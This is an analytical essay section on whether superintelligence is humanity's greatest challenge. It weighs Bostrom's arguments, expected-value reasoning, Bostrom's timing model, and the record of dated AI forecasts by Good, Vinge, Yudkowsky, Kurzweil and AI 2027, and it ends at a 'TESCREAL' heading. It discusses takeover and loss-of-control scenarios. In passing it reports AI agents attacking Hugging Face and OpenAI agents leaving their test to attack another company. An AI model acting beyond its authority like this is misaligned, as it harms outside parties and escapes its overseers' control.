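A person can reject every predicted date before 2033 and still think superintelligence matters more than anything else people will ever deal with. The best-known statement of that view is in the preface to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted when the book came out. Bostrom calls the prospect of superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", and adds that it is probably the last one, whether people succeed or fail. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hedged similarly in an endorsement on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, calling the future impact of AI "perhaps" the most important issue people have faced.

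Bostrom's "last challenge" recalls Good's "last invention." Gizmodo quotes Good's remark without its condition that the machine be docile. The shortened quotation implies that people can stop working, but Good made that depend on the machine's docility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

### Four reasons to rank it first

The case for Bostrom's claim rests on what would follow if people failed to control a superintelligent machine. The failure would be permanent, because the machine would stop anyone from taking back control. It would affect everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building the machine. The machine would also determine what happened to every other problem, from cancer to war. Bostrom compares this to the way the fate of some animal species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves. He says that humans have an advantage those animals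 lacked, because "we get to make the first move".

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom distinguished global disasters that humanity can endure from those that would end it or permanently cripple it. By that standard, the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples", since they didn't determine the long-term fate of the species. The phrase is a cold description of tens of millions of deaths, but he was judging these disasters only by whether their damage was permanent.

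| | Permanent | Affects everyone | Room to correct mistakes | Effect on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | almost certainly | yes | probably none | decides what happens to them |
| Nuclear war | probably not, if survivors rebuild | most people, through famine and lost trade | some before a launch, almost none after | makes most of them harder |
| Engineered pandemic | only if almost nobody survives | possibly | some, through quarantine and vaccines | makes most of them harder |
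| Climate change | partly | yes, unevenly | decades | makes many of them harder |

An engineered pandemic is the closest rival to superintelligence as humanity's greatest challenge. A pathogen that spread for months before anyone fell ill might reach nearly everybody. But a hostile superintelligence could also search for people who had isolated themselves, which a virus can't do.

The harm from climate change is less permanent, and Bostrom put moderate global warming among the disasters that humanity can endure. But climate change is much more probable, because it is already happening and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The four reasons concern only how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is, so they can't establish Bostrom's claim on their own.

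The last column shows a real asymmetry. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Cutting carbon emissions to zero, by contrast, would not make any AI safer. Bostrom also warns that systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons. Some of the danger from pandemics is therefore also a danger from AI, so the ranking is less clear-cut than the table suggests.

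### The expected-value argument

The usual way to bring in probability is to multiply it by the number of deaths. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so for a 5 percent chance of killing all of them:

0.05 × 8.3 billion = 415 million expected deaths

A 5 percent chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive today amounts to 415 million expected deaths, or nearly seven years of deaths from all causes at the current rate of about 170,000 a day. A 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people would amount to 200 million. If the risk from AI is 2 percent instead, its expected toll falls to 166 million, and nuclear war ranks first. A ranking that counts only people alive today therefore depends on probabilities that nobody can measure.

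A probability a thousand times smaller, 0.005 percent, gives 415,000 expected deaths. About that many people ordinarily die every two and a half days, and malaria kills more than that in a year. A risk that small would justify a well-funded research programme but would not make superintelligence humanity's greatest challenge.

Bostrom (2003) reached a similar view about people already alive. If they won't live long enough to benefit from settling other stars, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That puts extinction in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk is very important but doesn't override everything else.

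Counting future generations changes the result. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8.3 billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years, about 104 trillion people would be born. Even a 0.005 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of more than five billion lives. Bostrom used far larger figures, estimating that our supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and could support ten billion people around each. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space.

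This reasoning raises the importance of anything that could end humanity, so it applies as much to a virus capable of killing everyone as it does to AI. It applies less to nuclear war and climate change, because they would probably leave survivors whose descendants could still have that future. The argument also assumes that failing to bring a happy person into existence is a loss comparable to a death, and many philosophers deny this.

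### Tiny probabilities

With this many lives at stake, even a tiny probability can look decisive. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, which follows if the future could hold 10^16 people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this literally as a guide to policy. By the same logic, a person should hand their wallet to a stranger who offers to save 10^30 lives in exchange, unless they are almost perfectly certain that the stranger is lying.

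Defenders reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years was above 10 percent, which is high enough to take seriously without counting 10^16 future people. An airline would ground a plane with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts an estimate of that size, but it only addresses the chance of disaster. The chance that one donation or one law will prevent the disaster may still be tiny, and defending the donation by pointing to trillions of future lives repeats the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return.

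### Harms that are already here

Another objection is that worry about superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now, through fraud, biased decisions or lost work, and from older problems such as poverty. For example, a legislature that has time for only one AI bill in a session may pass one about extinction risk and leave victims of fraud with no remedy.

That objection is about how people divide their effort, and it could be right even if Bostrom's claim is true. A family may regard a house fire as the worst thing that could happen to it and still spend far more on food than on smoke alarms. Bostrom accepted something like this in 2003, when he wrote that the right cause for those who count only existing people would depend on where they were best placed to help.

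Work on present harms and work on superintelligence also overlap. AI agents harmed Hugging Face when they attacked it in 2026, and a reliable way to keep agents within their authority would help prevent such harm now and help with superintelligence later. Correcting a biased lending model has no such link to superintelligence, so the two kinds of work still compete for some money and talent.

### Whether everything depends on alignment

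*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the all-or-nothing view of alignment. Their list of "grand challenges" includes AI takeover, but also takeover by whoever controls the AI, new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

They think these would be hard partly because so many would arrive at once. They imagine the technological and political changes of the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

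MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an aligned superintelligence could help by thinking quickly on people's behalf, but some of the challenges will come before it exists. Some solutions also have to come first. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but a country already in the lead would have much less reason to sign.

If people with perfectly obedient machines would still have to decide who owns the asteroids and whether a digital mind can vote, then Bostrom's phrase about the last challenge is too strong. His claim about the importance of superintelligence would be stronger, however, because its arrival would raise more issues than whether the machines obey.

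### The optimists' case

Kurzweil and Altman both see superintelligence chiefly as a benefit. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and imagines a decade's research taking a year or even a month. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks a much richer world could afford policies that nobody can seriously propose today, and that people would find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He acknowledges "serious challenges" and suggests first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

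The first step on that path is the challenge that Bostrom calls daunting. Bostrom and Altman therefore disagree less about the stakes than about how likely people are to succeed. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi complains that Altman never explains how to solve alignment. He also thinks Altman's aims conflict, because Altman wants to give users a lot of freedom, but systems that act on what humanity collectively wants must sometimes refuse what individual users want. Altman would let society set broad limits on that freedom, but doesn't say what they should be. Zvi also points out that people can adapt to nearly anything except what kills them or takes away the resources they need to live.

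### The case against delay

Bostrom has since given the optimists a better argument. In his 2026 paper he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. The fatal condition is ordinary mortality. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when:

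(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Launching now or never aren't the only options, because safety research could lower the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes each year exceeds the share of people who die that year and whom a launch would have saved. Take a risk of 50 percent. If research removes a hundredth of it each year, a year's wait gains half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die in the model each year, and a launch would have saved half of them, so waiting costs 1.25 points. If research removes a tenth of the risk, the gain is about five points and waiting is clearly better. His formula gives these waiting times:

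| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom overstates the harm of a short delay. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so they lose little by waiting. With realistic death rates, the eight-month wait in the table becomes several years.

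In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers have a system they could deploy, then pausing for months or a few years so researchers can study it before deploying it. A pause at that stage improves safety more than an earlier one, because researchers can test the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by shifting the work to less careful developers, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

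Haggstrom finds the paper reckless anyway. It leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks developers should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His unease is supported by a footnote in which Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch that is certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would be acceptable under the simple model, provided that the rest live for 1,400 years.

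Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who count everyone who might ever live should always put safety first, while those who count only existing people have to balance safety against speed. The 2026 paper works out the second position, so it is less of a reversal than it looks. It also gives no reason to rank superintelligence lower as a challenge, because a decision with so much to lose on both sides is more important than one with a safe option. If a working superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million preventable deaths, and a failed launch could kill 8.3 billion people.

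### If it is decades away

None of these arguments depends on superintelligence arriving before 2033. If it arrived in 2060, when about ten billion people may be alive, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would mean 500 million expected deaths, more than the same chance would mean today. Likewise, an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2060 would be a greater danger than a flood due next week, even though sensible people would deal with the flood first.

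When superintelligence arrives affects what work is useful now. I. J. Good could describe the danger in 1965, but he had no large neural networks to test remedies on. Researchers who expect superintelligence in 2060 can reasonably leave much of the work to successors, who will have systems closer to it. But they can't leave all of it, because alignment might take thirty years to solve, and countries might need nearly as long to negotiate and enforce a treaty on sharing power.

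## How earlier predicted dates turned out

People have been predicting dates for superintelligence since the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does, extended the trend in hardware, and concluded that the largest computers would match the brain by about 2010. Computers reached his estimate roughly on schedule, but human-level AI had not been developed by then.

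Vinge's 1993 essay is harder to score because it contains two forecasts. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023 nobody had shown that they had the means, although a defender could say that only building such an intelligence would prove it. He also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the later limit has not yet passed. Because he gave no probabilities, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was if it has not arrived by the end of 2030.

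| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2000 | wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | apparently wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | wrong |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | nanotechnological war before 2015 | wrong |
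| Yudkowsky | 2001 | his institute's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020 | wrong |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | human-level AI by 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | singularity by 2045 | open |

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

At about twenty, Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, more than AI. He guessed in 1999 that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it badly enough to destroy the planet. His solution was to build a superintelligence first. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set 2010 as the target date and called 2005 preferable. The plan was to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. If nanotechnology came first, some people were to survive in space stations.

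He described 2010 as the probable deadline for reaching the singularity before more destructive technologies arrived, and said explicitly that it was not the most likely date. Some lists therefore unfairly count 2005 or 2010 as failed forecasts of superintelligence. But he based the deadline on a forecast about nanotechnology that turned out to be wrong.

In 2001 he did give his institute's best guess, which was that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. He once explained that he got the range of 2005 to 2020 by taking his real guess of about 2008 to 2015 and moving both ends outward until a date beyond them no longer seemed very likely. Even the widened range has now passed.

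Yudkowsky later disowned this work, telling readers on his website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as written by "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'".

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that these forecasts still matter. Yudkowsky had just written that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity", which frightened some readers mainly because it came from him. Garfinkel thought they should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who had studied the subject for a long time. He thought Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic, overconfident predictions, and pointed out that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembled the current one, since in both a new technology would soon kill everyone.

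Garfinkel also drew on Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest computers writing an AI that rewrote itself, and suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. Garfinkel thought a claim that extreme needed far stronger arguments than Yudkowsky gave.

Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked his examples, and critics objected to this. One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, the kind that could embarrass almost anyone who had put theirs online. Garfinkel replied that few people that age start an organization and spend years on such a belief. Another commenter defended Garfinkel, saying that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record.

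Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if he had learned from the mistake. He has written that hardly anyone around him in 1999 attached probabilities to forecasts, and that his younger self was at least "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He prefers that to giving a range of dates too wide to be proved wrong. More recently he has declined to name years, which avoids repeating the error but also means no one can check whether his judgment about timing has improved.

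The best reply to Garfinkel separates originality from calibration, or how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Yudkowsky saw earlier than almost anyone that controlling advanced AI could be a serious problem, and pioneers usually make some bad forecasts. On this view, readers should take his arguments seriously but discount his confidence. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed the early insight against the bad forecasts, though he still saw a bias towards drama. The two positions are fairly close. Both give readers reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone will die, but they do little to weaken the six-year claim, since his book gives no date.

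### Hoping to live long enough

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her colleagues expected to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

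In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general hypothesis in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's "law" is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

The evidence that forecasters tend to place the singularity within their own lifetimes is thin. Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly gathered predictions himself and found that half of them fell before the forecaster's death, assuming that everyone lived to 100. Half is not an impressive share under such a generous assumption, since any forecast of less than sixty years by a forty-year-old would fit, whatever the motive behind it. Kelly also suggested a more innocent cause, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths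 and so picture the future within their lifetimes.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea more carefully in 2012. They used a database that Yudkowsky's institute had commissioned, which held 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. They then counted the years from the prediction to that year and compared the result with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law were true, the dates should have clustered shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, but they didn't.

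AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reached the same conclusion by another method. If the law held, a sixty-year-old would expect AI much sooner than a thirty-year-old would, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the same database, the correlation was −0.017, which means age accounted for about 0.03 percent of the variation in waiting times.

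Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind into a computer might save the forecaster from death, while human-level AI wouldn't obviously do so, and wishful thinking should be strongest where the forecaster has the most to gain. This explanation fits Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough to benefit from the singularity, better than it fits someone who expects AI to kill them in 2031.

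### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of forecasters placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing. Experts did this about as often as amateurs, and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. A gap of about twenty years is convenient for forecasters because the event is close enough to deserve attention and funding now, but far enough away that few people will remember the forecast when the date comes.

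A predicted date can keep receding even when the reasoning behind it is sound. If a breakthrough has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the average wait is twenty years, and it's still twenty years after a decade without one. But most of the people in the database were predicting steady progress towards a goal, so their estimates of the time remaining should have shrunk.

The six-year claim is far outside the usual range of predictions. That doesn't make it more likely to be true, but in 2033 people can check it and question those who made it.

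### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than Vinge or Yudkowsky, and people disagree wildly about how well they turned out.

| Grader | What was graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94 percent correct or "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009, from the same book | 86 percent correct or "essentially correct" |
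| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | predictions for 2009, from the same book | just under a third true, about a third false |
| Luu | a list of predictions on Wikipedia | 7 percent correct |

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 115 of the book's predictions as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. His admirers still repeat the share he counted as entirely or essentially correct, as in the title *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026). Armstrong recruited volunteers through LessWrong to rate each prediction on a five-step scale from true to false. When volunteers later rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they judged more than half of them false.

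Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the book in January and 147 in October. The volunteers judged that he was wrong to predict that cars would use "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, but right that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted separately, these give him a score of 50 percent, though he would have got the second right by predicting no change.

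Most of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions is about what his words meant. He wrote that in 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and defended this by saying that a processor with several cores contains several computers. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, cites a market survey that expected such chips to have only about 6 percent of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. He argued that a few military and specialist products were enough to fulfill this prediction because he had never said the displays would be common.

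Rennie's sharpest example is a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. Kurzweil could say he meant that computing would move into phones and other small devices, but that had already happened, since people in the audience had such phones in their pockets.

Kurzweil fairly objected to a critic who listed five "false" predictions and ignored more than a hundred others. Some of his misses were very close. Phone apps that translated speech, for example, were not on sale in early 2009 but were popular by December. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. His forecasts about software have generally held up better than those about hardware and biology. In 1999 few people expected ordinary travellers to use machine translation in conversation twenty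 years later.

The software engineer Dan Luu makes a more damaging criticism, because it concerns Kurzweil's method. Luu argues that Kurzweil assumes nearly everything connected with information grows exponentially, and rounds the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would grow faster than they aged. The real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. By 2016, 15 years after the original prediction, Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

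Luu's 7 percent probably understates the accuracy of Kurzweil's whole record, since it comes from a different and shorter list. The volunteers' result is the most useful of the four, because they had no reputation at stake and could choose a middle category. The accuracy they found is also not unusual for futurists. Open Philanthropy examined 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in the 1960s for the year 2000. About 45 percent came true, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 percent. Kurzweil may predict about as well as other serious futurists, but he is much worse at judging his own accuracy.

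Luu also found that the better predictors knew their subject in detail and had changed their methods after mistakes, while the poor predictors applied one big idea to everything. He gave his only perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions.

### The sceptics' record

Caplan's method failed on AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later, and Caplan said he now expected to lose.

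Expert panels made the same kind of mistake. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a test of competition mathematics on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The professional forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and roughly 50 percent by 2025. A model reached 50 percent in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

In a larger tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Specialists in AI gave this a chance of about 9 percent, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it about 2 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, but the panels also underestimated progress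 on the tournament's other AI tests. Cotra, who expected much faster progress than the panels did, was still too cautious at the start of 2026.

Since about 2020, forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low, so Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions don't prove that AI always falls short of forecasts.

Forecasts about AI's effects outside the tests have often erred the other way, predicting change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Models became good at reading many kinds of scan, but that was only part of the job. The claim that the human era will end is also about AI's effects on the world, so Hinton's error is more relevant to it than the forecasts of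 Steinhardt's panel.

Sceptics can also make forecasts that are easy to score. Brooks has publicly scored his own in *predictions scorecard* since 2018. He gives each event a date before which it won't happen, a date by which it will, or the label NIML ("not in my lifetime"), which he defines as after 2049.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's forecasts for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that the quantities it could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, by the middle of 2025. The best models solved about 75 percent that August.

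This is a self-assessment, like Kurzweil's, but it deserves more trust because the forecasters had committed to numbers that outsiders could check, and they gave themselves an unflattering grade.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, people lose control of AI in December 2027, 32 months later. At 65 percent of that pace, the 32 months become about 49, which moves the loss of control to May 2029, still well before the December 2032 deadline. The extinction in mid-2030 would move to early 2033, just after the deadline. These estimates are crude because the later part of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and nothing measured in 2025 shows how fast that would happen. The scenario's forecasts for 2025 were also its least controversial, and a forecaster could get every benchmark right but still be quite wrong about whether an AI would conspire against its makers.

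### How much a missed date matters

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 80 percent of the time) or bad (right 20 percent of the time). After two of his predictions fail, the chance that he is good falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent. She should then mostly ignore his next date and believe whatever she would have believed without him. Ignoring his date doesn't give her a reason to think the event is far away.

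Alan Turing's best-known forecast shows how wrong it can be to conclude from a missed date that something will never happen. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time in a five-minute conversation. In 2000 no computer could do so reliably. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Turing's date was off by up to 25 years, but concluding in 2001 that machines would never succeed would have been a bigger mistake.

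The record is also a biased sample, because critics and admirers collect the forecasts that support their views, and hardly anyone remembers a cautious forecast that was roughly right. Kokotajlo became well known partly because his 2021 description of the years up to 2026 proved unusually accurate. That is evidence of skill, but many people were writing about AI in 2021 and some were bound to do well by luck, so his next forecast will probably be less accurate than his first.

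Every extinction forecast whose date has passed must have failed, because otherwise nobody would be here to check it. Their perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence about how dangerous the past was than it seems. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of human-level AI by 2010, since plenty of people would have been around to see them come true.

Forecasts from measured trends have been more accurate than forecasts from intuition, at least about the thing measured. Computing did keep getting cheaper, as Moravec and Kurzweil said it would. They went wrong when they used the price of computing to predict machines with minds or longer human lives, which the trend did not measure. METR's time horizons measure something much closer to the ability to do research, and a forecaster who extends them by two years has better evidence than Vinge had. She still has to guess how long a time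 horizon an AI needs before it can replace a researcher. There is no trend to extend for the claim that a superintelligence would take control from people, so a date for that depends on the kind of judgment that has failed most often.

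## The charge that singularitarianism is a religion or a sales pitch

Some critics ask why people keep making these forecasts. Their answers include faith, money and unexamined ideology. These criticisms apply to the believers rather than to the four premises, which could be true even if people believe them for bad reasons.

### Floridi's two churches

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has made the charge of religion at length. Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), ascribes three "dogmas" to Singularitarians:

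1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. People alive today have a primary responsibility to prevent it or make sure that it is benign.

He thinks this resembles an apocalyptic faith, with good fighting evil, an urgent deadline and a hope of salvation. He calls the opposing church the "AItheists" and gives John Searle as his example. AItheists hold that computers only shuffle symbols and therefore cannot think, and conclude that there is nothing to discuss.

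Floridi thinks both churches are wrong. By "true AI" he means machines with minds, like those in science-fiction films. He accepts that such machines are logically possible but considers them "utterly implausible", because nobody knows how to begin building one and we understand little about our own brains.

Much of Floridi's case concerns the word "could". He accuses Singularitarians of presenting what is only logically possible as likely. When a woman who already feels unwell says she could be sick tomorrow, she means that it is likely, whereas a man who says he could be a butterfly dreaming that it is human means only that the idea contains no contradiction. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, adds Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Being unable to disprove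 that the teapot exists is no reason to believe in it.

The teapot comparison is a good answer to people who argue only that nobody has ruled superintelligence out. One reply to Floridi, in The Next Web (2016), came close to this by arguing that something which hasn't happened yet still might. But the comparison doesn't answer the argument from trends, because that argument relies on measurements of growth over time, and nobody has such measurements for the teapot.

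Floridi also calls Singularitarianism irrefutable. That may be true of a singularity without a date, but the six-year claim can be refuted. His two jibes about dates also conflict. In 2015 he wrote that Singularitarians prefer dates so distant that they won't live to be proved wrong. In 2022 he suggested that Kurzweil had chosen 2029 because it follows his eightieth birthday, a version of the Maes-Garreau charge that forecasters pick dates they will live to see.

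### What machines have done since

Some of Floridi's claims about machines were specific enough to test. Twitter users turned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into an admirer of Hitler within 16 hours, and Floridi's 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* described Tay as "the state of AI today". In 2022 he used Tay again and extended the description to any realistically foreseeable future.

He had also promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before July 16, 2018. No program did. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, which he called a very low bar.

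Three years later GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each questioner chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. Questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that instruction the figure fell to 36 percent, not significantly better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

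The details partly support Floridi, who complained that human judges fail the test by asking useless questions. Questioners made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they said something strange or tried to make the machine ignore its instructions.

In *GPT-3* (2020), Floridi and Chiriatti reported more basic failures. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 correctly, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it gave 50000. When asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it produced irrelevant text. Floridi and Chiriatti thought questions like this, which require a grasp of meaning, could still expose any machine. A later paper, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, says language models sometimes struggle with simple mathematics. The FrontierMath results of 2026 have made that claim outdated.

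Floridi consistently replies that a machine must be able to pass the Turing test to be intelligent, but that passing doesn't prove intelligence. A robot mower and a person can leave identical lawns, but nobody concludes that the mower has a mind. In his view, engineers have built machines that can get things done without being intelligent.

No test score can refute that, but it also makes Floridi's position irrelevant to the six-year claim. If a machine does AI research better than people without understanding any of it, the first premise is still true. Floridi compares such machines to a dishwasher, which outperforms people without thinking. But a dishwasher can't act outside its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test and attacked another company.

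### The comparison with the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the hopes of AI enthusiasts with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He discussed Moravec and Kurzweil, who he said imagine that robots and AI will create a "fantastic paradise". Believers in the traditions he had in mind expect an imminent break with the present world, new bodies fit for the next one, and salvation for a group of people. These three expectations match Kurzweil's views fairly well but are a poor match for a forecast of extinction.

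| | Christian apocalypse | Kurzweil's singularity | Yudkowsky and Soares's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent break | Christ's return | 2045 | whenever somebody builds a superintelligence |
| Transformed body | resurrection | brains linked to the cloud | none |
| Who is saved | the faithful | people who merge with AI | nobody |
| What causes it | God | people and machines | people and machines |
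| What people should do | repent | prepare to merge | not build it |

Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) gives a longer list of stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer, and the deceptive superintelligence resembles the Antichrist. Religion News Service points out that religious prophets tell people to repent, while those who fear AI tell developers to work on alignment.

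The resemblance doesn't justify Thelot's conclusion that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". Thelot illustrates the stages with an approaching asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit the same pattern, and governments should still listen to them. The pattern may explain why people find a story gripping, but it doesn't show whether a warning is true.

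Thelot also asks who would be saved, and suspects it would be those who could afford the technology. That is a serious question about the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicts, regardless of any resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

### TESCREAL

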